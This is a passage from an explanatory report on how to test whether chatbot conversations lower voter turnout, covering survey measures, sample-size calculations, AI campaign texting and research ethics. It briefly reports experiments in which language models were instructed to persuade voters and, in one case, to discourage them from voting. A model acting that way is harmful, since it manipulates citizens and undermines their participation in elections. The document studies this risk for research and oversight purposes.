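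Attitude scales can't distinguish reasonable distrust from unwarranted cynicism without some check on the facts. Suppose an AI tells a voter about her mayor's bribery conviction. Researchers could ask her to rate both the mayor and other politicians. If her rating of the mayor falls from 7 to 2 and her rating of other politicians stays at 6, she has drawn a reasonable conclusion from the evidence. If her rating of other politicians also falls to 2, she has generalized from one conviction to people it didn't involve. It would also help to ask how many local officials she thinks have taken bribes, since an estimate that has moved away from the true number is better evidence of unwarranted cynicism than a low trust score.

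### How well do people predict their own voting?

Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, compared whether people said they would vote with official records of whether they did. The data came from 29,403 pre-election interviews across seven surveys. For each answer, the table gives the percentage of people who went on to vote.

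| Answer before the election | 2008 presidential | 2009 New Jersey | 2011 Wisconsin recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, definitely or almost certain | 86.7% | 45.8% | 82.7% |
| Probably | 74.4% | – | 59.6% |
| 50–50 | 66.7% | – | 45.3% |
| No | 54.7% | 29.3% | 39.5% |
| Don't know | 76.3% | 42.4% | 51.1% |

In 2008, most of the people who said they would not vote did vote, though only 201 people gave that answer. The New Jersey survey is more useful for studying demobilization because it covered irregular voters, specifically Black and Hispanic people who had voted in 2008 but not in 2006. More than 3,000 of them said they would not vote, and their turnout was only 16.5 points lower than that of people who said they would.

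Suppose a chat leads 100 of 1,000 such voters to change their answer from yes to no, so that intended turnout in the survey falls by ten points. If those 100 then vote at the same rate as others who said no, the chat reduces actual turnout by about 17 votes, or 1.7 points. The real loss could be larger or smaller, because people whose answer changes after a chat may differ from people who would have said no anyway.

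Rogers and Aida suggest several reasons why people vote after saying they won't. Some may want to end the interview. Others may not foresee that a campaign or a friend will get them to the polls, or may be bad at predicting their own behaviour. People may also say no to express disapproval of politics. A chat that makes people cynical could increase these protest answers, which would lower stated voting likelihood even if turnout stayed the same.

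Past behaviour predicted turnout better in all three elections. The table shows how much of the variation in turnout each kind of information explained, in statistical models that also included age and gender.

| Information about the voter | 2008 presidential | 2009 New Jersey | 2011 Wisconsin recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own prediction | 4.0% | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Past voting | 10.8% | 5.5% | 18.1% |
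| Both | 12.3% | 6.9% | 22.1% |

Among people who had voted in both previous general elections but said they would not vote in 2008, 76% voted. Among those who had voted in neither but were almost certain they would vote in 2008, only 65% did.

Data on past voting can make the comparison between groups more precise and help find the irregular voters whose decisions a message might affect. It can't replace stated likelihood of voting as an outcome, because a conversation can't change what someone did two years ago.

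How a person says she will vote may also help predict whether she does. In Rogers, *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote*, campaign callers spoke to people who said they would vote and guessed which of them would. People the callers rated as certain to vote were twice as likely to vote as those they rated unlikely. A second study suggested that the callers were picking up nonverbal signs of uncertainty and deception, which a typed answer after a chat wouldn't contain.

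### Letting people choose not to vote

A question about vote choice is more informative if "I would not vote" is one of the answers. Suppose 100 people support X before a chat. Afterwards, 88 choose X, four choose Y and eight say they would not vote. X has lost 12 supporters, twice as many to abstention as to Y. If the only answers were X and Y, those eight would have to pick a candidate or skip the question, and a researcher might record a much smaller loss.

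The answer is still a prediction, so it has the same problems as stated likelihood. Researchers should also keep "don't know" separate from abstention. In New Jersey, people who didn't know whether they would vote turned out at nearly the same rate as those who said yes. If a balanced conversation makes people less sure which candidate they prefer, counting all those people as non-voters would greatly exaggerate demobilization.

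### Why lower efficacy may not mean lower turnout

A fall in efficacy is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Groskurth and colleagues review evidence that people with high internal efficacy take part more in campaigns and community activities. But participation also seems to build confidence, which may explain part of the association. The external efficacy scale is even harder to interpret, because people who score low on it are more willing to protest. A message that convinces people that politicians don't listen might lead some of them to protest.

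Most voters can also lose a little efficacy without changing their decision. In the earlier example of Riker and Ordeshook's equation, the voter's net benefit from voting was $3. If a chat lowers her estimate of the chance that her vote is decisive from one in 1,000 to one in 1,250, her expected benefit falls from $5 to $4 and her net benefit falls to $2, so she still votes. The same $1 loss would keep a voter home if her net benefit had been 50 cents. The effect on turnout therefore depends on how many people were close to staying home, which the average efficacy score doesn't measure.

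Researchers have linked negative campaigns to a small fall in efficacy. A fall like this is still worth reporting, either as a harm in itself or as a reason to check whether voting changed.

### Small acts and official records

Researchers who can't wait for an election can give people a chance to act, such as a link to look up a polling place or start registering to vote, a petition to sign, or an option to donate part of a bonus. These acts take some time or money, so they are harder to fake than a rating on a scale.

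Each act is an imperfect measure for different reasons. A regular voter already knows where her polling place is, so not clicking the link to look it up doesn't show that she is disengaged. Lookups can even fall as voting gets easier, because people who get the correct address from a chatbot don't need the link. Starting a registration is relevant only to people who aren't registered or have moved. Petitions and donations apply to more people, but someone who has given up on elections may still sign a petition, especially if she thinks it's a better way to be heard. Signing also can't replace an attitude scale, because the petition experiments found that one can change without the other.

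With validated turnout, researchers don't have to guess whether an intention or a click will lead to a vote. But the share of interviews they can match to an official record depends partly on how they recruit people. In Rogers and Aida's 2008 surveys, 93% of interviews were matched when interviewers called people from a voter file, compared with only 54% when they dialled random numbers. Rogers and Aida also had usable records from only 39 states, and they caution that the absence of a recorded vote doesn't prove that a person stayed home.

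### Avoiding campaigns

A new measure can look like evidence about abstention when it actually measures something else. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine being contacted about an issue they cared about by a campaign that disagreed with them. They randomly varied whether the contact came from a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or to persuade.

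In an experiment by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, people who read about a chatbot were more inclined to avoid future campaign contact, by 0.38 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.50 points in Britain. Persuasive aims had a similar effect. The chatbot made no detectable difference to people's willingness to take part in the conversation itself (+0.02 and −0.03 points). The three avoidance questions form a reliable scale (0.90 in both countries), but they measure avoidance of campaigns, not of voting. The experiment did not measure turnout, and nobody in it talked to a chatbot.

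Avoidance could still reduce turnout indirectly. If AI outreach annoyed 100 people so much that they stopped answering the door to canvassers, about three of them might not vote as a result, based on the average effect of canvassing in major American elections.

### Can mixed feelings keep people home?

A chatbot that makes people more moderate could also make them less politically active. In 2002 the political scientist Diana Mutz argued that people who hear opposing views from those around them take part less in politics. Some become ambivalent because they see strong reasons on both sides, and find it hard to act. Others stay out of politics to avoid upsetting people they know. A private conversation with a chatbot could make someone ambivalent, but it doesn't put friendships at risk, so only the first explanation carries over.

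To tell ambivalence from indifference, which look alike at the midpoint of an ordinary opinion scale, researchers can ask separately how strong a person's favourable feelings (P) and unfavourable feelings (N) are, and combine the answers with a standard formula:

Ambivalence = (P + N) ÷ 2 − |P − N|

On scales from 1 to 5, someone with strong feelings on both sides (5 and 5) scores 5. Someone who hardly cares (1 and 1) scores 1, and a firm supporter (5 and 1) scores −1.

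*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), an experimental study from the German research institute ZEW, shows that a chatbot can move people towards the middle. In December 2024, 811 Americans who were for or against the current level of support for Ukraine talked to GPT-4o for up to six minutes. In the treatment group, the model tried to persuade participants to choose the midpoint of a seven-point scale. These participants ended 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the control group, and the effect was still detectable a month later. They were also slightly less certain of their opinions.

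Some of the apparent loss of certainty could come from the control group becoming more certain, because Walter instructed the control chatbot to leave people more confident in their existing views. A chat about an unrelated topic would have been a better baseline for this outcome.

Walter also gave participants a chance to read a news article and to copy a message to their representative in Congress. Very few people did either, and the two groups did not differ significantly. If 12 of about 405 people in each group had copied a message, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.3 percentage points, so even a fall from 12 people to five would have been within it. In a second experiment, on immigration, a chatbot, human persuaders and a written text all moved people towards the middle to a similar degree. Its behavioural test was how much of a dollar people gave to someone with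 the opposite opinion, which isn't a political act. Neither experiment measured turnout.

Later research does not establish Mutz's claim as a general rule. *A meta-analysis of the effects of cross-cutting exposure on political participation*, by Matthes, Knoll and colleagues, combined 48 studies with more than 70,000 participants. The political scientist Kai Arzheimer summarizes the result in *What we were reading* as insufficient evidence for either a positive or a negative effect.

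A moderating chatbot could still demobilize people despite that average. People who enjoy politics may both seek out more arguments and vote more, which could hide a discouraging effect of disagreement in studies that didn't randomly assign exposure to it. Instead of becoming ambivalent, some people who hear the other side come away with a better understanding of why they disagree, and may be keener to vote.

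## How would a participation test of a language model be designed?

A test could measure whether a conversation with a language model lowers turnout by combining a neutral control, irregular voters and official voting records. None of the AI experiments described so far combined all three. Asking the same people about their preferences would show whether they had also changed their minds. The main difficulty is sample size, because researchers need about 39,200 people in each group to detect a fall in turnout of one percentage point, and hundreds of thousands to detect smaller falls.

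### Three kinds of chat

Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of three groups, or arms. Everyone talks to the same language model for about the same time, but the conversations differ:

- **Neutral chat.** The model talks about an unrelated topic such as gardening, and avoids politics and making plans.
- **Ordinary answers.** Participants ask their own questions about the coming election. The model answers as it would for any member of the public, with no instruction to persuade.
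- **Persuasion.** The model argues for one candidate. The researchers choose the candidate at random, so about half of each side's supporters hear the case for their own candidate and half hear the case for the opponent.

Suppose turnout is 50% after the neutral chat, 49% after ordinary answers and 47% after persuasion. Ordinary answers have lowered turnout by one point, although nobody told the model to influence anyone. Persuasion has lowered it by three points, two more than ordinary answers did. Without the ordinary-answers group, researchers would attribute all three points to persuasion and miss a side effect of everyday use.

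No arm of the test needs a model that tries to discourage voting. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, the model had to win over opponents and discourage them from voting at the same time, which made the result hard to interpret.

People will ask about different things, such as what a ballot measure does or whether voting is worth the trouble. Researchers could have everyone write down a question before random assignment, then let only the ordinary-answers group ask the model theirs. They could then compare people in different arms who had the same kind of question. If they instead sorted people by what they asked during the chat, they would have nobody in the neutral group to compare them with. All participants should still get a link to official voting information so that nobody goes without a polling place address.

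The same layout can compare several models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) randomly assigned people to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4, with the model given either a general instruction to persuade or an instruction to use information. A placebo group watched an unrelated video. A turnout test would use the neutral chat instead.

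### Who takes part, and when

The best participants are people who vote in some elections and skip others. Researchers can find and invite them using a voter file, which also provides each person's voting record from before the chat. Before random assignment, participants would agree to let researchers use their records.

Testing irregular voters also requires fewer participants. In the logistic model of voting described earlier, a push that lowers turnout by one percentage point in a group where half the people vote would lower it by only 0.36 points in a group where 90% do. Turnout varies less in the second group, which partly offsets the smaller effect, but researchers would still need about 2.8 times as many people to detect it.

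A possible schedule is:

1. Six weeks before the election, participants report which candidate they prefer, how strongly, how settled that choice is, and how likely they are to vote. They also answer questions about efficacy and cynicism.
2. A few days later, a computer assigns them to an arm and they have the chat.
3. They answer the same questions immediately afterwards.
4. Three or four weeks later, still before the election, they answer them again.
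5. After the election, researchers look up the official record of everyone they assigned, including people who dropped out.

Many participants will miss the fourth step. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, 3,412 of 5,198 participants (about 66%) returned after five weeks. Far fewer people leave during the session. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5% of participants in each of their four comparisons of AI with human persuaders, though the losses differed between conditions in two of them. Official records matter most for the third of the sample that doesn't return for the follow-up, since the chat may have caused some of them to leave.

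Researchers should wait for the complete voting record, because early returns can mislead. In an experiment with about 7.1 million people before the 2018 midterms, text messages that only told people to vote early led them to vote sooner but didn't increase turnout, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. A count that stopped before election day would have made the messages appear to increase turnout.

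A single chat may also be too little exposure. People who use chatbots often might have dozens of conversations before an election, and Chen and colleagues and Hackenburg and colleagues both say their experiments don't cover repeated use. Researchers could offer half of each arm one chat and the other half one chat a week until the election, though comparing the two halves would require a larger sample.

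### Crossing preference with participation

The main analysis compares everyone assigned to each arm. Researchers can write it as a regression equation:

Voted = a + b × (ordinary answers) + c × (persuasion) + adjustments

"Voted" is 1 for people who voted and 0 for people who didn't. Each term in brackets is 1 for people in that arm and 0 for everyone else. The adjustments cover past voting, age and original preference. If b is −0.012, ordinary answers lowered turnout by 1.2 percentage points compared with the neutral chat.

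Researchers would then estimate the effect on preference in the same way. For the persuasion arm, they can measure how far people moved towards the candidate the model argued for. Ordinary answers aren't meant to favour any candidate, so for that arm it makes more sense to count how many people changed their minds and how many now hold their preference less strongly.

Together, the two effects give four possible results:

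| | Turnout falls | Turnout does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Preference changes** | The chat changes minds and also keeps people home | The chat changes minds only |
| **Preference does not change** | The chat keeps people home, and an opinion study would miss it | The chat does neither |

These are results for a whole arm, and the people who changed their minds may not be the people who stayed home. In the petition experiments, for example, opinions changed mainly among non-supporters and signing mainly among supporters. Researchers can learn more by putting each participant in one of four categories, according to whether her preference moved by at least ten points and whether she voted. Here are invented results for two chats that both lower turnout by two points:

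| Out of every 1,000 people assigned | Neutral chat | Chat A | Chat B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same preference, voted | 450 | 430 | 400 |
| Same preference, did not vote | 450 | 470 | 400 |
| Preference moved, voted | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Preference moved, did not vote | 50 | 50 | 120 |
| Turnout | 50% | 48% | 48% |

Chat A didn't change how many people switched preference, so the 20 lost voters look like people who kept their preference but lost their reason to vote. After Chat B, twice as many people changed their preference, and the number of non-voters rose only among people who had changed. Some of these non-voters may have given up on their candidate without wanting to vote for the other one. The table doesn't prove this for any individual, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done after a different chat.

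Dividing each count by the number of people assigned to that arm avoids the bias that can come from comparing turnout only among people whose preference moved. Among those people, 50% voted after the neutral chat and 40% after Chat B. But Chat B moved an extra 100 people, who may have had weak preferences and poor voting records to begin with, so the ten-point gap may not mean that Chat B reduced turnout.

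### Choosing subgroups before the data arrive

Whom people preferred at the start and how often they had voted are the two characteristics that matter most. Researchers could reasonably sort participants into supporters of each candidate and undecided voters, then split each group into people who voted in at least half of recent elections and people who voted in fewer. In the persuasion arm, they would also separate people who heard the case for their own candidate from people who heard the case against.

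Hackenburg and colleagues found their contrast between supporters and non-supporters in an exploratory analysis, which they had not committed to in advance. A turnout test would be better evidence if the researchers named the same groups beforehand, because they could not then choose groups based on the results.

They would need to keep the list short, though. Detecting a one-point difference between the effects in two equal halves of a sample takes about 157,000 people per arm, four times as many as detecting a one-point effect in the whole sample.

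### When "no effect found" means no effect

A small study will usually find no significant effect on turnout, whether or not the model is harmless. A model should not pass the test just because the study was small. Researchers should therefore decide in advance on the smallest fall in turnout that would matter, then test whether they can rule out a fall of that size or larger.

Mobilization campaigns give some idea of how large a change in turnout has to be to matter. The texts in the 2018 experiment raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points on average, as Northeastern Global News reports. Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues, in *Moving the campaign from the front door to the front pocket*, found an average rise of 0.74 points in four Danish experiments with more than 300,000 voters. VoteAmerica's *2018 Cold SMS Overview* describes a text that raised turnout by half a point, at a cost of $44.56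 per additional vote. If organizations will pay that much for such an increase, a decrease of the same size is worth avoiding.

These effects are averages over everyone who was texted, and most of those people probably spent a few seconds on the message. One percentage point seems a defensible limit for people who hold a whole conversation with a chatbot. If the roughly 20 million Americans who used chatbots for election information in 2026 were all eligible to vote, a one-point fall in their turnout would mean about 200,000 fewer votes.

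Choosing the limit requires judgement, and a developer testing its own model has a reason to choose a generous one. With a limit of five points, a harmless model would have an 80% chance of passing a test with only about 1,700 people per arm. But a model that kept three of every 100 users from voting could also pass if the sample were large enough.

For the equivalence test, researchers check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −1 and +1. If they care only about harm, the lower end is enough. The table shows four possible results with a limit of one point:

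| Estimated effect (points) | 90% interval | Does the test detect a fall? | Does it rule out a fall of one point or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.8 to 0.4 | No | Yes |
| −0.2 | −2.5 to 2.1 | No | No |
| −0.6 | −0.9 to −0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| −1.8 | −2.4 to −1.2 | Yes | No |

The first two rows have the same estimate, and papers would often report both as "no effect on turnout". The first result needs about 38,000 people per arm and is good evidence that the model is close to harmless. The second needs only about 2,600 per arm and does not rule out a fall in turnout of two points or more. The BallotBot study is an example of the second kind, with a margin of error on turnout of around five points.

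### How many people?

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each arm:

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × 7.84 ÷ d²

Here p is turnout without the treatment and d is the fall to detect, both as proportions. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall of size d if it exists. With 50% turnout and a fall of one percentage point, n = 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01² = 39,200.

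| Fall in turnout | People per arm | People in three arms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,568 | 4,704 |
| 3 points | about 4,360 | about 13,100 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 29,400 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 117,600 |
| 0.3 points | about 436,000 | about 1.3 million |
| 0.2 points | 980,000 | 2.9 million |

The equivalence test needs a similar sample size, about 42,800 people per arm for a limit of one point if the true effect is zero. Testing two arms against the neutral chat, and correcting for the two comparisons, raises the 39,200 per arm to about 47,500.

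An online panel would quickly run out of participants. Prolific, the survey platform that Chen and colleagues used, had around 110,000 active users in the United States, fewer than the 117,600 in the one-point row. The two-point test would need more than a quarter of those users, all of them irregular voters willing to share their names. The conversations would cost about $70,000 at $2.39 each, not counting the other surveys and the record matching.

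Adjusting for past voting records reduces these numbers modestly. In Rogers and Aida's Wisconsin survey, past voting, age and gender together explained 18.1% of the variation in turnout, which would cut the required sample by the same share, from 39,200 people to about 32,100. Among the irregular voters in their New Jersey survey, these variables explained only 5.5%, which would cut the sample by about 2,200 people. Past records predict turnout best in samples made up mostly of people who always or never vote, who are also the people a chat is least likely to affect.

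### When few people chat

Outside a paid survey, most people ignore an invitation to talk to a chatbot. Suppose a campaign invites a random half of its list, 10% of those people accept, and the chat lowers their turnout by two percentage points. Turnout in the invited half then falls by only 0.2 points, and detecting that drop takes 980,000 people in each half.

The placebo design described earlier needs a much smaller sample. If researchers invite everyone and randomize only those who accept, the effect is the full two points and 9,800 people per arm are enough. At 10% acceptance, filling both arms takes 196,000 invitations, a tenth of the original number.

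Late randomization misses any effect of the invitation itself. An unwanted message might put some people off politics even if they never answer it.

A study can also have a large estimate but little precision. *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects* analysed an app that let people text their friends before the 2018 midterms. It estimated that the messages raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points among the people they reached, with an interval from 1.2 to 15.3. The low end is about the effect of a volunteer's phone call, and the high end is nearly twice the effect of Michigan's strongest mailing.

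### Campaigns that text voters with AI

American campaigns began using AI to talk with voters on a large scale in 2026. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. More than 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

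Convos, the company that ran the system, gives its AI agent a client's policies, biography and event details. The agent sends a short "starter text" and then answers people's questions. The company encourages clients to disclose the use of AI in that first text, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that Convos held its 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin in less than three weeks.

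Others followed. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reported that Convos aimed to work with more than 100 campaigns in 2026, up from ten the year before, and that a competitor, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts by July. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that by late October a growing number of midterm campaigns were trying AI texting, including that of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

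A campaign like the one in Wisconsin could measure its effect on turnout by randomly choosing a fifth of its 1.1 million names to receive no text. After the election, it would use the voter file to compare turnout in the two groups. At 50% turnout, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.33 percentage points in either direction. Vote Forward ran randomized tests of its letters in the 2023 election for the same court, so the method is practical there.

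The holdout would mostly measure the effect of the starter text, since fewer than 1% of recipients replied. The conversations alone could lower overall turnout by 0.33 points only if they lowered it by about 36 points among the people who had them. To study the conversations, the campaign would need to randomize a second time, assigning half of the people who reply to talk to the AI and the other half to get a fixed message with a link to official information. With 10,000 replies, that comparison could detect a 2.8-point difference in turnout.

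According to NPR, Vector Political's reply rate is higher, at 5–10%, and 10–20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. If 5% of the Wisconsin recipients had replied, the second comparison would have had 55,000 people, enough to detect a difference of 1.2 points.

As of early December 2026, no turnout result from a random holdout appears to have been published for any of these AI texting campaigns. Taylor's easy win doesn't show whether the texts helped, hurt or did nothing. Older work on chatbots and turnout includes *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?* (Mann 2020), which pointed out that impersonal contact usually does little to mobilize people, and that a computer is impersonal by definition even when it imitates a conversation. Today's models imitate conversation much better, so results from earlier chatbots might not carry over.

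A campaign may avoid a holdout because it could lose votes. If a text raises turnout by 0.25 points, leaving out 220,000 potential supporters loses about 550 votes, which could matter in a close race. A campaign that can't afford to text its whole list can create a holdout without losing votes by choosing the recipients at random. Campaigns may also resist publication. Firms told NPR that clients want to protect their methods and worry about how the public will see AI texting. Nonprofit groups that mobilize voters are more promising partners. Vote.org, for example, worked with the researchers on the 2018 texting experiment.

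### Paid attention and exposure

Panel studies pay people to read what the model writes. In Hackenburg and colleagues' tests of attitude change, the median persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes, a length they say would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. An effect that depends on this much attention could be far smaller in an election campaign.

Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a survey experiment's effect would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. If the median applied to turnout, a two-point fall in a panel study would shrink to 0.28 points in the real world, and detecting it would take 500,000 people per arm. The question was about YouTube advertisements, so this is only a rough guide for chatbots.

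Survey results may also fail to carry over to real campaigns. Earlier survey experiments found that information about election security greatly increased trust in elections. But when Thad Kousser and colleagues analysed a randomized campaign that gave such information to conservative Texans in 2024, neither turnout nor general confidence in elections rose, according to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*.

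Ben Tappin, a co-author of several of the AI persuasion experiments, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that a message's total effect is the number of people who see it multiplied by its average effect on each of them. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones, so differences in exposure usually matter more. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news, however much AI they use.

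Chen and colleagues' attempts to recruit users on Facebook and Instagram fit this argument. They showed 8,253 of them an advertisement offering $1 to talk to a chatbot, and 73 sent it at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million such conversations. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people.

Yet Chen and colleagues estimate that the conversations would win 57,000 votes and the YouTube campaign 21,000. They assumed that the video would keep 1% of its effect outside the survey and the chatbot 100%. If the video kept 14%, the median expert's figure, it would win about 294,000 votes. The ranking depends almost entirely on how much of each effect remains outside the survey, which nobody has measured for chatbots.

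For demobilization, the exposure argument makes the ordinary-answers arm more important than the persuasion arm. If a campaign's chatbot talks with 10,000 people and lowers their turnout by two percentage points, it prevents 200 votes. If ordinary answers lower turnout by only 0.1 points among 20 million people, they prevent 20,000. Paying panelists to read the messages may exaggerate the effect of ordinary answers less than that of unexpected texts, because people who ask a chatbot a question already want the answer. A panel could even underestimate the effect of ordinary answers if people read an answer more closely when they need it.

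A fall of 0.1 points is far too small for any panel to detect. Tappin's argument shows where such a small effect would do the most damage, but it is not evidence that the effect exists.

### Paid panel or field partner?

Paid panels work well for measuring how a conversation affects the people who have it. Measuring the effect on a whole electorate requires a partner who can contact hundreds of thousands of voters. The sample sizes below assume 80% power, and those for turnout also assume that half the control group votes.

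| Question | Setting | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Does a chat change efficacy, cynicism or interest by a tenth of a standard deviation? | Paid panel | about 1,570 |
| Does a chat lower turnout by two points among people who have it? | Large paid panel matched to voter records | 9,800 |
| Does one model lower turnout by half a point more than another? | Field partner, with random assignment after people agree to chat | about 157,000 |
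| Does offering people a chatbot lower turnout by 0.3 points overall? | Field partner, with a random holdout | about 436,000 |

A campaign is a suitable partner for studying persuasion, but it won't want to distribute a chatbot that gives neutral answers about its opponent. To study how ordinary answers affect turnout, a civic group or an election office could offer a random sample of voters access to a general-purpose chatbot, then check the voter file to see who voted. An AI company already has far more users than such a programme would reach, but it would need their names and permission to find out whether they voted.

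## How can demobilization be tested without keeping people from voting?

If a turnout test shows that a chat kept people from voting, the researchers caused those lost votes. In a test with 9,800 people per arm, a true two-point fall means about 196 fewer votes from the persuasion arm. Detecting a smaller effect means losing more votes, because halving the effect quadruples the sample needed. The loss doubles to about 392 votes for a one-point fall and reaches about 1,300 for a fall of 0.3 points.

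The missing votes could also change who wins if they are concentrated in one close race. Researchers can nearly eliminate that risk by spreading participants across many districts. Protecting the participants' own votes is harder, and every way of doing it makes the test less informative.

### Whose consent is enough?

Desposato (2015), in *What Scholars and Citizens Think of Experimental Ethics*, argued that a study's size and impact matter little if participants are fully informed and agree to take part. Their consent addresses the harm to them, but the candidates and other voters in the district have not consented.

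The American Political Science Association (APSA) adopted its current *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research* in 2020. Under these principles, researchers should generally not compromise the integrity of a political process without the consent of the people they directly engage. APSA allows exceptions when the risk is minimal. The intervention should resemble what people meet in everyday life, be too small to alter the result, and not spread false or misleading information. Millions of people already ask chatbots for answers, so a chatbot's ordinary answers meet the first condition.

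APSA also has little concern about studies that measure informed volunteers' behaviour in the laboratory, even if the volunteers change their opinions and there is a small chance they later vote differently. A turnout test measures the vote itself, so it does not clearly belong in this category.

Researchers can get informed consent for a chatbot study without revealing who is in which arm. They can tell everyone that the AI may argue for a candidate, that the study is about political participation, and that they will look up who voted. Knowing this may make people more likely to vote. In the Michigan experiment, the mailing that added "You are being studied!" raised turnout by 0.7 percentage points more than the civic-duty mailing alone. All the arms would get the same disclosure, so the comparison would still be fair, but it might underestimate how much the chat discourages voting outside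 a study.

### How much could a study change the result?

The simplest check is to multiply the number of participants by the largest plausible effect and compare the result with the expected margin. Suppose a congressional district has 500,000 registered voters, and forecasters are 95% sure that the winner will lead by at least 20,000 votes. Researchers assign 9,800 people there to a persuasive chat. If the chat keeps at most 10% of them home, and all of those would have voted for the expected winner, the margin shrinks by at most 980 votes. If it also converts another 10% from the winner to the runner-up, the margin shrinks by a further 1,960, because each conversion takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. The total is at most 2,940 votes, well below 20,000.

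Slough (2024), in *Making a Difference*, proposes a stricter test that makes no assumption about how persuasive the message is:

Largest possible impact = S × (a or 1 − a, whichever is larger)

S is the share of registered voters who get a message, or miss one, because of the experiment, and a is the share of those people who would otherwise vote for the expected winner. The experiment should go ahead only if twice its impact is smaller than a cautious forecast of the margin, set so that there is only a 5% chance of a closer race.

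In the example, S is 9,800 ÷ 500,000, or 1.96%. In the worst case, a is 1, so twice the impact is 3.92% of registered voters. The cautious forecast of the margin is 4%, so the study just passes. Adding 9,800 people who get ordinary answers would double the 3.92% to 7.84%, so the study would fail.

Slough warns against using average effects from earlier studies, because an average near zero can hide large changes in individual votes. The near-zero average effect of Acronym's advertising campaign, for example, may have concealed opposite effects on the two sides. Still, it is hard to believe that one chat could change all 9,800 votes in the same direction. The strict test is most useful when a study passes it, because then nobody has to argue about what is plausible.

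Passing is easy for a national sample. If researchers spread 19,600 people evenly over the 435 House districts, each district has about 45, who could shift the margin by at most 90 votes. Two complications remain:

- Participants may influence the people they live with. If each has one housemate who votes, the limit doubles to 180 votes.
- Someone who stays home misses every contest on the ballot. A town council race can turn on a handful of votes, so researchers should also limit how many people they recruit in any one town.

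Avoiding close races limits what an experiment can show. When Slough applied the rule to Colorado's 2018 elections, it barred any experiment in 33 of the 65 state House races and two of the seven congressional races. Voters in the remaining districts have better reason to think that their votes won't matter. A chatbot that tells them so might have less effect on them than on voters in close races, because they already believe it.

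The rule protects only the result. All 196 people in the opening example could lose their votes in a study that passes.

### The Montana mailer

In October 2014, political scientists at Stanford and Dartmouth sent 102,780 mailers to about 15% of Montana's registered voters. The mailers placed candidates for the state Supreme Court on a scale from liberal to conservative, with Barack Obama and Mitt Romney as reference points. The researchers wanted to know whether this information would make people more likely to vote in the judicial races. They titled the mailer a "Voter Information Guide" and printed the state seal on it without permission.

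The researchers believed they could not change the result, because neither race had been close in the June primary. They also sent more mailers to liberal-leaning voters (64,265) than to conservative-leaning ones (38,515), to offset an expected difference in turnout. But one race had become much more competitive by October, and outside groups eventually spent more than $1 million on it.

The study would almost certainly have failed Slough's test. The mailers could in theory have shifted the margin by 205,560 votes in an election where 373,831 people voted. To pass in the worst case, the researchers would have needed a safe forecast of about 78% to 22%. In the most favourable case, where half the recipients would have backed the winner anyway, they would have needed about 64% to 36%.

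Montana received more than 100 complaints about the mailer, more than it received about any other election activity that year, according to the state Commissioner of Political Practices' *From the Commissioner…* Before the election, the presidents of both universities apologized to voters and asked them to ignore the mailer, in a letter that cost Stanford $51,343 to send.

The commissioner's May 2015 ruling, *McCulloch v. Stanford and Dartmouth*, found that the mailer was campaign advocacy and that the universities had broken the law by failing to register and report their spending. Montana has no exemption for academic research. The universities paid nearly $13,600 to settle the case (Associated Press, 2017).

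No review board had examined the Montana study in advance. The Dartmouth researcher had submitted only a smaller New Hampshire study to the university's board, and the Stanford researchers had submitted nothing. Jeremy Johnson, a political scientist the commissioner hired to examine the case, thought Dartmouth's board would probably have approved the mailer anyway. In Good Authority's *Campaign experiment found to be in violation of Montana law* (2015), he explained that review boards look for harm to individual participants, and a mailed flyer does an individual little harm. The community bears the risk of a changed election result. A board reviewing a chatbot study might also overlook that risk, so researchers should include the outcome bound in their application.

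### A model with orders to discourage voters

The American experiment by Lin and colleagues carried almost no risk of changing the election result. Only about 1,150 people, recruited online across the country, talked to a model that was supposed to discourage them from voting. If people did what they said they would, a fall of 0.7 percentage points in intended turnout, about the largest the data allow, would have meant about eight fewer votes.

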